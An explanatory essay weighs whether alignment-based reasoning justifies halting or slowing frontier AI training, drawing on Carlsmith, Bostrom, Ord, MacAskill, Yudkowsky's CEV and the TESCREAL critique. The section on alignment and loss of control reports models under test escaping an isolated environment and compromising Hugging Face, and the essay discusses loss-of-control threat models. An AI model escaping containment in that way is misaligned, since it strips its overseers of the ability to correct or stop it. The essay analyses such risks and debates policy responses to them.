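# Can an alignment-first view of the future justify halting or slowing frontier AI training?

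## What is being asked for, and the argument in outline

Capability restraint is any deliberate limit on how fast or how far artificial intelligence (AI) advances. Most proposals for it target frontier training, the training runs that produce the most capable AI models of their time. Some advocates want to halt these runs, while others want to slow them or put them under a single authority. Many of the proposals rest on the alignment-first view of the long-run future. This view holds that somebody will sooner or later build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task, and that how good the future is depends mainly on working out how to align it before anyone builds it. People disagree about how much restraint this view can justify, since delay has drawbacks and somebody would have to impose it on everyone else.

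### Frontier training, and why a government could limit it

A large AI model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run an enormous dataset through the model and repeatedly adjust the weights so that it predicts the data better. This is the slowest and most expensive stage, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), and it gives the model its basic capabilities. In later stages, developers train it to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

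Frontier training can be regulated because its scale requires a large data centre and power supply, which an inspector can find. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would generally cover systems that took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of a mid-2020s AI chip, would need about 317 years at full speed to do that many. Ten thousand such chips would need about twelve days, and longer in practice, because no cluster runs at full speed.

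Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, considers this dependence on computing power from a very specific supply chain a significant source of leverage for anyone who wants to restrain AI. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but speaks only for himself in the paper.) The leverage is limited because some chips get past the restrictions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, helped to get restricted chips to China.

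Carlsmith points out that algorithmic research is much harder to monitor than chips, so any computing power that escapes a limit can do more as methods improve. Suppose, for illustration, that each year better methods halve the computation needed for a given capability. After three years, a run of 10²⁵ operations would achieve what once took 8 × 10²⁵, and an unchanged cap would no longer limit capabilities much. The Sanders–Casar bill would have an official adjust the threshold annually, presumably for this reason.

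### Alignment and loss of control

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or users intend, or what is good. A system that faithfully serves a dictator fits the first definition but not the second. Even the first is hard to achieve, because developers do not write a model's goals down. They reward behaviour they can observe and hope it comes from the disposition they wanted, but quite different dispositions can produce the same behaviour in a test.

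Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off an AI system. Small and temporary versions have already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* lists this among several such incidents at three companies. People could still stop those models, but advocates of restraint fear a system so capable that nobody could stop it.

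Alignment also does not guarantee control. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement from late 2026, OpenAI concedes that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Someone who accepts this has a reason to limit superintelligence even if alignment succeeds completely, and so does not need the alignment-first view to justify limits.

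### Pause, pacing, centralisation

A pause is a stop to frontier training for a fixed time or until stated conditions hold. Its exit condition consists of the test for ending it and whoever judges that test. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. Because this test is administrative, the pause could end with alignment unsolved, or drag on if an unwilling president left posts empty.

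The same bill also contains a permanent ban on superintelligence. According to a summary cited by MeriTalk, the ban covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is a much lower bar than far exceeding the best humans at nearly everything, so the ban might cover systems that few people would call superintelligent.

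Pacing slows capability gains without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes pacing to mean controlling when AIs above a specified capability level come into existence in a given jurisdiction. One way to do this is to make companies wait before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems are used to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that withholding a finished model from the public does not count as pacing, because capabilities inside the company grow as fast as before.

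Centralisation places frontier training under one project, body or small group of states. This would not necessarily slow training, since a single project with everyone's chips could move faster than the companies do now. In practice, though, demands for a pause and for centralisation overlap. Carlsmith explains that an international regime that only halts progress (which he calls "red-lighting") is fairly simple to design, but most advocates also want alignment research to continue and want a way to approve further steps once they are safe ("green-lighting"). A body that approves steps has to evaluate the systems, and Carlsmith thinks this will be difficult to do across several countries without sharing algorithms and other secrets among them. So someone who supports a pause may find that the workable version looks a lot like centralisation.

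All of these demands give some people power over others, so two ideas from political philosophy are relevant. Legitimacy is the right to impose a rule on people, which is separate from whether the rule has good effects. Suppose a doctor without the authority to do so locks the doors of an apartment block during an outbreak, and the infection stops spreading. The residents can admit that the quarantine worked and still object that she had no right to impose it. Pluralism is the view that people reasonably hold different values and that institutions should leave room for them. A school canteen that offers halal, vegetarian and ordinary meals is pluralist in this sense, because it can feed everyone without deciding which diet is correct.

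### The argument

The case for imposing restraint on alignment-first grounds has five premises.

1. Misaligned superintelligence could permanently end human control over the future.
2. That loss would be very great.
3. Restraint lowers the chance of it.
4. The costs of delay, and of the powers needed to enforce it, are smaller than what restraint gains.
5. Those who impose restraint have the right to do so.

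The first four amount to a comparison of expected costs. Write *p* for the probability of losing control if AI development carries on unrestrained, *q* for the probability under restraint, *L* for the size of the loss, *D* for the cost of delay and *E* for the cost of the enforcement powers. Restraint is worth having if

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *D* + *E*.

Premise 5 appears nowhere in the inequality. The doctor's quarantine may pass a test of this kind easily, and the residents' complaint would stand.

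The loss in premise 1 would be permanent because a system better than its overseers at planning, hacking and persuasion could prevent them from correcting it. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, wrote in a November 2026 letter that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it said it was highly uncertain. It also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Some people reject the premise. Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist quoted by the news site Common Dreams, denies that superintelligence is coming and says the danger comes from the people who control AI.

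Well-known figures have estimated *p*, or something close to it. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on the foundations of AI, gives a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke in 2025 of a one in four chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). These are personal judgments about loosely described outcomes. They also don't show how much restraint would reduce the risk, which is the most important quantity in the argument. If *p* is 15% and a pause removes a fifth of the risk, the gain is three percentage points. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to treating the risk as a fixed probability, because he thinks it depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see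 inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. His company sells such models, so he has an interest in the answer, but his point is sound and fits premise 3 rather well.

Nearly everyone can grant premise 2 in a modest form, because permanently losing control would wreck almost any plan people have. Advocates of long or burdensome restraint often need *L* to be so large that a small cut in its probability outweighs years of delay. An impersonal view can support this, because it counts the lives of possible future people as well as those of existing people. A person-affecting view counts only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, so it yields a far smaller *L*. Critics charge that the case for restraint then rests on narrow values, since *L* is enormous only for someone who has already decided what the future should contain. That decision sets a value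 target, meaning the values or outcome that a plan for the future is meant to secure, and other people need not share it. Even a bland statement such as OpenAI's core belief that AI should "maximize human empowerment" has a value target, which someone who cares most about animals or God might not rank first.

Premise 3 rests on Carlsmith's claim that making each generation of AI safe takes time, and that developers who lack that time will fail. This holds even if AIs do most of the alignment research. The objection from backfire is that restraint could make *q* larger than *p*. Careful developers might slow down while careless ones, or authoritarian states, carry on. A pause might also build up an "overhang", a stock of unused progress that arrives all at once when the pause ends, before society has adapted to it.

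There is some evidence on the Chinese part of this worry. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans so closely. They follow partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Slower American progress would leave them less to follow, so limits on American companies' computing power or methods would use up a sizeable part of the US lead, but probably not all of it. Lifland and colleagues make the same point about theft, arguing that American companies would have worse models to steal. But ChinaTalk deliberately chose middling scenarios, and its conclusion offers little reassurance about a halt of several years.

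The first of two objections to premise 4 concerns people who die during the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is even roughly right, *D* includes a great many deaths for each year of delay.

The other objection, and the one that worries Carlsmith most, concerns concentrated power. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, for example, a federal agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their lives and oversee the destruction of forbidden ones, offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and offending companies could be forcibly dissolved. Premises 3 and 4 are in tension here, because weak enforcement lets training move to unmonitored places, which shrinks *p* − *q*, while strong enforcement raises *E*. An advocate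 has to defend both premises for the same regime.

Consent is the difficulty for premise 5. Nobody has asked most of the world whether it wants superintelligence sooner, later or at all, though supporters of restraint emphasise only the lack of consent to having it sooner. Sanders says that a handful of technology companies should not control humanity's future. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, wants an immediate halt to the training of new frontier models, a deal with China, and democratic government rather than the industry setting the agenda. A vote in Congress would partly authorise limits on American companies. It is harder to see how it could authorise the rest of the bill's programme, which includes using export controls to stop anyone building superintelligence in other countries, whose people have no vote in the matter.

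### The position in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, leading AI companies were calling for slower progress and some legislators wanted a ban, but no binding limit on frontier training was in force. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI had proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable"; Casar replied, in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, that Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control. The Sanders–Casar bill had gone to committee in both chambers and had the support of some AI company employees, but was unlikely to pass, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The accord that President Trump and six technology executives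 signed in September is voluntary. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate by Lau and colleagues' count. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any law has to survive a presidential veto. The Democratic majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override one. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain wants an international agreement before it legislates at home, and hopes to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to get one. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, described a US federal framework that the administration had not published, and it was unclear even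 which models it covered.

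## Bostrom's 2003 case for delay and the idea of a long reflection

Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) gave an influential argument that the loss *L* is far greater than the harm of delay *D*, although the paper seems at first to support the opposite conclusion. Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, asked what humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space. He was writing about advanced technology in general and said little about AI.

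### Lives lost per second

Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. An advanced civilisation might build computers around each star that perform 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so each star could run 10²⁵ simulated minds and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If each mind lives for a century, then a century's delay forgoes 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ every second. For readers who doubt that a simulation can be a person, Bostrom also gives a lower figure of more than ten trillion potential lives per second, based on ten billion biological humans per star.

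Bostrom does not think this is an argument for hurrying, because humanity might never settle space at all. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Delay loses a small part of the future, whereas an existential catastrophe destroys all or nearly all of it. He concludes that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

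The figure is easy to reconstruct. Suppose the usable future lasts a billion years and every year of it is equally valuable. A delay of ten million years gives up 1% of that future. Cutting the chance of losing everything by one percentage point gains about 1% of it in expectation, so the two roughly balance. More generally, let *T* be the length of the usable future and *d* the length of the delay, with *p* and *q* the risks without and with restraint, as before. Waiting is worthwhile if

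(1 − *q*) × (*T* − *d*) > (1 − *p*) × *T*,

which rearranges to *d* < *T* × (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*). With *T* at a billion years and *p* − *q* at 0.01, the longest worthwhile delay is ten million years when *q* is close to zero. It is twenty million when *q* is one half, because postponing a future that may never come costs less.

Both sides of the comparison are fractions of the same future, so it makes no difference whether a second of delay wastes 10²⁹ lives or ten. The length of the future matters a great deal, but the argument still works if the future is much shorter than Bostrom assumes. In *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord notes that a typical species lasts about a million years and that humanity is about 200,000 years old. If 800,000 years remain, reducing the risk by one percentage point is still worth about 8,000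 years of delay. Someone who rejects simulated minds and space travel altogether can still find that any pause under discussion would give up only a tiny fraction of the future.

Bostrom's argument may justify delay too easily. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called for delaying superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That is a delay of at most about 14 years. With a billion years at stake, it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by one part in 70 million. Nobody can tell whether a policy changes the risk by that much, or in which direction. An opponent could equally claim that the delay raises the risk by one part in 70 million, perhaps by causing a war over enforcement, and multiply by the same stakes.

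Ord shares some of this discomfort. He told the Future of Life Institute that arguments from a tiny chance and an enormous future population had always struck him as "a bit like a trick", even when he could not find the faulty step. He prefers to offer several reasons for preventing catastrophe, including that it would be terrible for the people alive at the time and that a generation that inherited everything from its ancestors would have failed to pass it on. These reasons don't depend on multiplying a small probability by a huge population, and people with quite different values can accept them. But they provide no way to weigh risk against time, so they cannot settle how long a pause should be.

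A better reply is that the risk from AI may not be tiny. If it is several per cent, and restraint would remove a percentage point or more, nobody has to rely on one part in 70 million. The dispute is then about whether restraint would remove that much.

The exchange rate also depends on an impersonal view that adds up welfare across people and gives later lives full weight, though Bostrom thinks somewhat weaker assumptions would do. On a person-affecting view, he calculated, extinction would cut about 40 years from each of some six billion lives. That would make it comparable to poverty or disease, very important but not completely dominating. And if some people now alive could survive long enough to benefit from advanced technology, they would have a reason to want it quickly, an idea Bostrom developed into a model of their interests in 2026. (The phrase "astronomical waste" has since drifted.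 A forum reference entry, also called *Astronomical waste*, notes that authors often use it for the loss from extinction, although Bostrom meant the loss from delay.)

### Security first, then reflection

Bostrom concludes that humanity should reduce existential risk, and Ord also addresses what should happen afterwards. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he proposes that humanity first reach existential security, where existential risk is low and stays low, then undertake a long reflection, and only then set about achieving its potential. He counts more than extinction as existential risk, since a surviving civilisation could end up "locked into a terrible form" (quoted in *The precipice*, a page of extracts from the book).

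The requirement that risk *stay* low is stricter than it sounds. *What is existential security*, a forum summary of Ord's idea, quotes his arithmetic. At a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, which is about 5% of the time it has already survived. If instead the risk fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be

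(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 90%.

Ord therefore speaks of a risk budget that humanity has to spread over its whole future.

The philosopher William MacAskill, who promoted the idea of a long reflection with Ord, describes it in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) as a stable state in which people are safe from calamity and debate what a flourishing society would be. The reason to do this before taking irreversible steps is that values may become locked in. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill compares history to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but which may later cool and set. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, calls three parts of this picture contentious: that society is fairly plastic now, that people can shape the values of the future, and that rigidity tends to follow plasticity. For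 an advocate of AI restraint, it is enough that a superintelligence with fixed goals, and the power to protect them, could make some values very hard to change, even if the third claim does not hold as a general rule of history.

MacAskill now presents the long reflection as one version of "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He proposes aiming for things that would be useful for many possible futures, such as scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk and the ability to avoid war. He is wary of designing the final future itself, because past utopias look dystopian now. This partly answers the charge that the alignment-first view aims at too narrow a set of values, but it does not settle whether to pause. MacAskill gives the choice between accelerating AI for its benefits and slowing down for wisdom and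 security as an example of what a conception of viatopia would have to help people decide.

A pause now would also differ from the long reflection because Ord puts reflection *after* existential security, whereas a pause in the 2020s would take place in a world with nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics. Carlsmith rounds up Ord's estimate of existential risk from causes other than AI, from about 6% per century to roughly 10%, or 0.1% per year. If safe superintelligence would eliminate this risk, each year of waiting adds about a tenth of a percentage point of existential risk. A one-point reduction in AI risk would then offset about ten years of delay, a millionth of Bostrom's ten million years.

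So Bostrom's exchange rate holds only if the waiting itself is safe. This doesn't refute the case for restraint, but it raises the reduction in AI risk needed to justify a delay. On Carlsmith's estimate of the background risk, a 14-year delay would have to lower AI risk by about 1.4 percentage points, and people could at least use evidence to argue about whether it would. The estimate is uncertain, and Carlsmith thinks the background risk may rise as AI makes biological weapons easier to build, or fall if people use weaker AI tools to improve their defences. Superintelligence might also leave much of the danger in place for some years. If it removed only half, each year of waiting would add half as much risk.

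### The value of being able to stop

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open while there is more to learn. A pause can be ended later, but extinction is permanent and lock-in is by definition very hard to undo. Ord describes humanity's potential as the set of all futures it could still bring about. Extinction reduces that set to a single future in which humans make no more choices.

A made-up example shows how much this is worth. Suppose that safe superintelligence has a value of 100, carrying on without it has a value of 20 and catastrophe has a value of 0, and that current alignment methods have an 80% chance of working. Building now has an expected value of 80. If researchers could first run a test that reliably shows whether the methods work, humanity could build if they do and abstain if they don't, which would raise the expected value to 84. The test would justify a delay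 that loses up to 4. If researchers could also repair faulty methods in the meantime, waiting might be worth considerably more. But if the test reveals nothing, it adds no value to offset the loss from the delay. The irreversibility of extinction is not enough on its own to justify waiting, because somebody has to learn or fix something during the wait.

Carlsmith applies similar reasoning to the *ability* to restrain AI, which he calls "building the brakes". He wants governments and companies to be able to stop if stronger evidence shows they need to. Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely could support building this ability and hope never to use it. Carlsmith also challenges opponents who admit that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only if it significantly restrains AI. If they still reject restraint, he says, their plan for those scenarios is to die.

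That is a good argument against making no preparations. It is weaker against people who fear the brakes themselves, because a body that can stop training holds that power even before using it. Carlsmith is fairly relaxed about a domestic regulator, because America's Federal Aviation Administration can certify aircraft without building any. He is much more worried about international enforcement. He says the surveillance needed to be highly confident that nobody was running a secret research project would be "extremely scary". So a national brake probably has a small *E* but cannot stop developers in other countries, while an international one may have a large *E*.

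A pause also becomes harder to sustain over time. Carlsmith cites an estimate that algorithmic improvements halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continued during a pause, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Carlsmith expects progress to slow during a pause, and guesses that a large coalition could sustain one for at least a few years, potentially longer, but he doubts it could do so for decades. A realistic pause would therefore be a tiny fraction of the delay that Bostrom's calculation would justify.

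The opposite worry is that a pause might never end. A permanent ban on superintelligence might be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, if it permanently and drastically curtailed humanity's potential. On that assumption, a pause that cuts the risk of extinction by three percentage points but has a 5% chance of never ending makes things worse. The forum essay *AI pause will likely backfire* warns that a pause could bring permanent global tyranny, and cites Matthew Barnett's argument that pauses can become indefinite.

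Advocates can reply that a ban is easier to undo than extinction, because a later generation could repeal it. This holds for a ban under governments that answer to their citizens, but not under a tyranny. Carlsmith replies that a permanent ban is not really feasible, because enforcement would be too imperfect to last. He also thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake. Some other supporters of restraint are less sure. In *Deconfusing pauses long term moratorium vs slowing AI*, one participant in a forum discussion values a moratorium of years or decades only if people eventually lift it, while another leans towards an indefinite one.

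In an interview with Robert Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause because a pause implies that development resumes automatically. Under a moratorium, society would need a compelling case for lifting the ban. He argues that people who impose enormous risks on strangers should meet ordinary standards of evidence, and that nobody has established either the safety of superintelligence or the legitimacy needed to create it. This burden of proof is reasonable, but it makes it more likely that a ban remains after it is no longer needed.

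It is also a change from 2020, when Ord told the Future of Life Institute that he did not recommend trying to slow technology. He said then that other countries would get ahead of any that held back, and that campaigners would probably just alienate the people they wanted to persuade. By the later interview he thought an international agreement might be feasible. Wiblin summarises the reason as being that, if progress is gradual, increasingly capable systems will make the dangers visible, whereas sceptics assume the dangers will remain abstract and controversial.

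### Problems that alignment would not solve

*Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems*, a forum essay, argues that a pause would be valuable even if researchers solved alignment, because other dangers could still ruin the future. Its examples include AI-assisted coups, the mistreatment of AI systems that can suffer, and moral error. The essay argues that working on these problems separately is a poor bet if any one of them could be catastrophic, whereas a pause gives people more time to work on all of them.

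The natural objection is that an aligned superintelligence could help with the rest, including the long reflection. The essay responds that a system with fixed values would require people to get the moral philosophy right before building it. A corrigible system, which obeys its controllers and lets them change its goals, would allow people to keep reflecting, but whoever controlled it first could use it to take over the world. A long reflection after superintelligence would need an impartial form of government that nobody has yet designed.

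One commenter thinks the dilemma is false because a system could refuse to help with a power grab while allowing changes to its values through a legitimate process in which many parties sign off. The essayist replies that this refusal would itself be a fixed value, which developers would have to specify correctly with no chance to revise it. The commenter's middle option seems coherent, so the dilemma is not a proof. But nobody has shown how to build such a system, and the commenter still supports a pause or a significant slowdown.

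Another commenter argues that these are political problems rather than research problems. If alignment means that a system does what its owners would want on reflection, an aligned system will protect animals or prevent coups as long as its owners care about those things, which leaves a political struggle over who the owners are. The essayist accepts much of this but expects power-hungry people to win that struggle. If the commenter is right, extra years help only if people use them to build institutions that can limit whoever wins.

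The follow-up essay, *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, makes a similar concession. It points out that factory farming continues even though nearly all moral philosophers agree it is wrong. The essay still favours a pause on balance, but doubts that one is achievable or would even help. This weakens the forum argument considerably. Although a pause gives people the opportunity to deal with these problems, factory farming suggests that they may well not take it.

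### Whether waiting lowers the risk

All of these arguments depend on *p* − *q* being positive and large enough to notice, and Carlsmith estimates how large it must be. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, a rate of 0.75%, and his figure for background existential risk is 0.1%. He reckons that even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misalignment by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. The exact threshold depends largely on how much weight one gives to future generations. He thinks this rate of progress is quite easy to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades, because researchers would make the easiest gains first.

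This is one informed person's judgment, and he assumes an idealised pause that everyone obeys and that ends when it should. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that a pause would instead make alignment research worse by confining researchers to models like GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. In a pause that began in 2026, researchers could study far more capable systems, but the argument would still apply because some failures may appear only in systems that nobody has built yet.

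Carlsmith's preferred regime partly addresses this. He wants each new level of capability to require approval, rather than a single long pause followed by a return to racing, so that researchers can keep working on real systems. AIs would do much of this work, since human alignment researchers are scarce and slow. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of a ban, would instead use the time to enhance human intelligence, so that smarter people could solve alignment. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade if it relies on changes to biological brains, and he is not confident that any coalition could hold that long.

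His threshold also implies when a pause should end. Carlsmith criticises advocates who would keep a pause in place until there is something like a formal proof of safety, or who would impose one for a misalignment risk of 1% or less without asking how fast the risk is falling. If the background risk is 0.1% a year and only humanity's long-run survival counts, a pause should end once another year of it would lower the risk from misalignment by less than 0.1 percentage points. Nobody can measure changes that small, so whoever had the power to end the pause would have to rely on judgment.

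## Coherent extrapolated volition and the charge of a narrow value target

Whoever judges when to end a pause needs some idea of what the future should contain, and so does anyone who holds the alignment-first view, because a system has to be aligned to something. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), a well-known early answer, proposed that the first superintelligence should work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act on that. Critics suspect that answers like this pass off one group's values as everyone's, and that demands for restraint have the same fault.

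Yudkowsky thought it was harder to design a goal system that would not automatically wipe out humanity than to choose a goal. For example, an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. But he thought somebody still had to choose a goal, since a project could solve every technical problem and then fail by choosing the wrong one.

### What people would want if they knew more

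Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond. The diamond is in box B, but Fred guesses wrongly and asks for box A. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this idea to the whole of humanity:

1. An AI models each person's mind in as much detail as it needs.
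2. It works out how each person's wishes would change if that person knew more, thought faster and were closer to the person they wish to be.
3. It takes account of how people would influence one another, because nobody's values develop in isolation.
4. It looks for wishes on which the results strongly agree, and acts on those.
5. Those wishes can include replacing the whole procedure with something else, such as a constitution or a different AI.

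Step 2 changes more than people's factual beliefs. In another example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. In fact he hates Steve, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own hatred. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it.

Predictions of this kind can go wrong, so Yudkowsky wants the AI to track three quantities. Spread is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wish is. Muddle is how far the wish contradicts itself. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are today. If spread and muddle are too high, the AI should ask a programmer or shut itself down safely rather than guess.

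Coherent extrapolated volition counts the wishes of everyone alive, about six billion people when Yudkowsky wrote. The programmers get no extra weight, and neither do the wise, because whoever defined wisdom would in effect be taking over the world. Yudkowsky defends this by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and sincerely fear making a moral mistake. Neither he nor they would agree to build it around the other side's values, but each side could advise the other to consult everyone and look past present errors, so he takes that advice himself.

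### Where wishes conflict

CEV does not simply count votes. A weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. It is also easier to block something than to bring it about. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not making everyone eat more of them. (He revised the paper within days, and decided that these rules might belong in a later system, because a starting procedure that required compromise could be too hard to improve.)

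Coherent extrapolated volition does not guarantee protection for minorities. Yudkowsky considers a case in which only 20% of people care about fairness once the AI has extrapolated their wishes. The other 80% might then let anyone with enough computing power create and torture innocent minds, or might exclude the 20% altogether. He refuses to prevent this with a bill of rights because he expects he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. His main safeguard is a possible "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it.

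He also rejects the liberal alternative of extrapolating each person separately and giving everyone what they want. He argues that this would permanently fix the rules for how individuals interact, whereas a collective procedure could still choose an individualist system later. This is a reasonable argument about keeping options open, but it will not reassure someone who thinks that certain rights should never depend on what a majority would want, however well informed.

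### Why a near miss could be worthless

Yudkowsky preferred modelling whole minds to writing down moral principles because people have hundreds of drives, and a list of ten would leave out most of them. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, he argued that leaving out even one part of human value could make the future worth almost nothing. He imagined a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, so it replays a single excellent experience until the end of time. He also imagined a mind that enjoys the feeling of discovering things and helping friends but never does either.

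On this view, value behaves more like a product than an average. Suppose ten things matter and a future scores 1 on nine of them and 0 on the tenth. The average is 0.9, but the product is 0. This exaggerates Yudkowsky's view, since he claims only that some omissions are this bad, but it shows why an almost aligned superintelligence might be much worse than an aligned one.

*On the fragility of values*, a forum post, limits the claim by arguing that values are fragile while somebody is trying to define them but fairly robust afterwards. An AI that pursued both a complete description of human values and an unrelated goal could still produce a good world, provided it sacrificed little of those values for the other goal. A commenter adds that a world can contain plenty of something nobody is maximising, such as carbon dioxide in the modern world.

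If Yudkowsky is right, the loss *L* covers many outcomes besides extinction, and researchers have to get alignment very nearly right. Both points favour a longer pause, but they also make it matter more whose values the system ends up with. On this point, critics of his approach and others like it say that the target is one movement's utopia, that it favours humans over their successors, that it assumes there is one right answer, and that it expresses an urge to control the future.

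### One movement's utopia

The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argues that people who want to race towards superintelligence and people who fear it share a vision of immortality, abundance and trillions of people among the stars, and disagree only about whether AI will deliver this future or destroy it. Torres places the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause in the moderate middle of the same movement.

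In their joint paper, Gebru and Torres trace the vision to twentieth-century eugenics. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they argue that the movement uses the language of safety to avoid accountability while it centralises power.

Torres has some good evidence that the vision affects what people are prepared to sacrifice. Yudkowsky was asked how many people may die to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. He answered that enough should survive to rebuild the population, in which case "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday." Someone who cares mainly about people alive now would find a war that kills most of them nearly as bad as extinction. So the value target helps determine how large an enforcement cost *E* an advocate will accept.

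The label does little to explain who wants a pause, though. Torres applies it to Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, and the investor Marc Andreessen has applied it to himself. These people disagree widely about whether anyone should slow AI down. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* adds that atheists finding purpose in improving the world is not sinister, and that Torres's case for the danger relies mainly on wild thought experiments. A claim about AI risk can also be true even if the people who first made it had unpleasant intellectual ancestors.

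Gebru and Torres also do not want anyone to build AGI. As Jaiswal (2025) summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that engineers can test a system with a specific purpose but cannot properly test one whose uses nobody has defined, and they prefer systems with a limited scope. This argument for restraint does not depend on colonising space. It also suggests that they object less to restraint itself than to some people's reasons for it and to who benefits.

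### Humans and their successors

Robin Hanson, an economist, regards future AIs as humanity's descendants. He argues that people who fear them largely fear having descendants with different values, which they should expect even without AI. Matthew Barnett argues on utilitarian grounds that a civilisation of unaligned AIs might contain as much value as a human one, since its members might be conscious and might want things worth having.

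CEV does favour humans in one clear way. Only people contribute to the initial extrapolation, and humanity's extrapolated wishes then determine whether to include chimpanzees and, presumably, AIs.

Yudkowsky would deny that he wants to preserve present-day human values. He points out that much of America in 2000 would have horrified Americans in 1800, and he expects that something about even a very good future would horrify people now. In *Value is Fragile*, he welcomes a galaxy full of strange beings with pleasures he could never understand, but he doesn't think such a galaxy would appear by default. A mind that wants paperclips would make paperclips instead, because wanting a varied and surprising universe is itself a human value that somebody has to act on.

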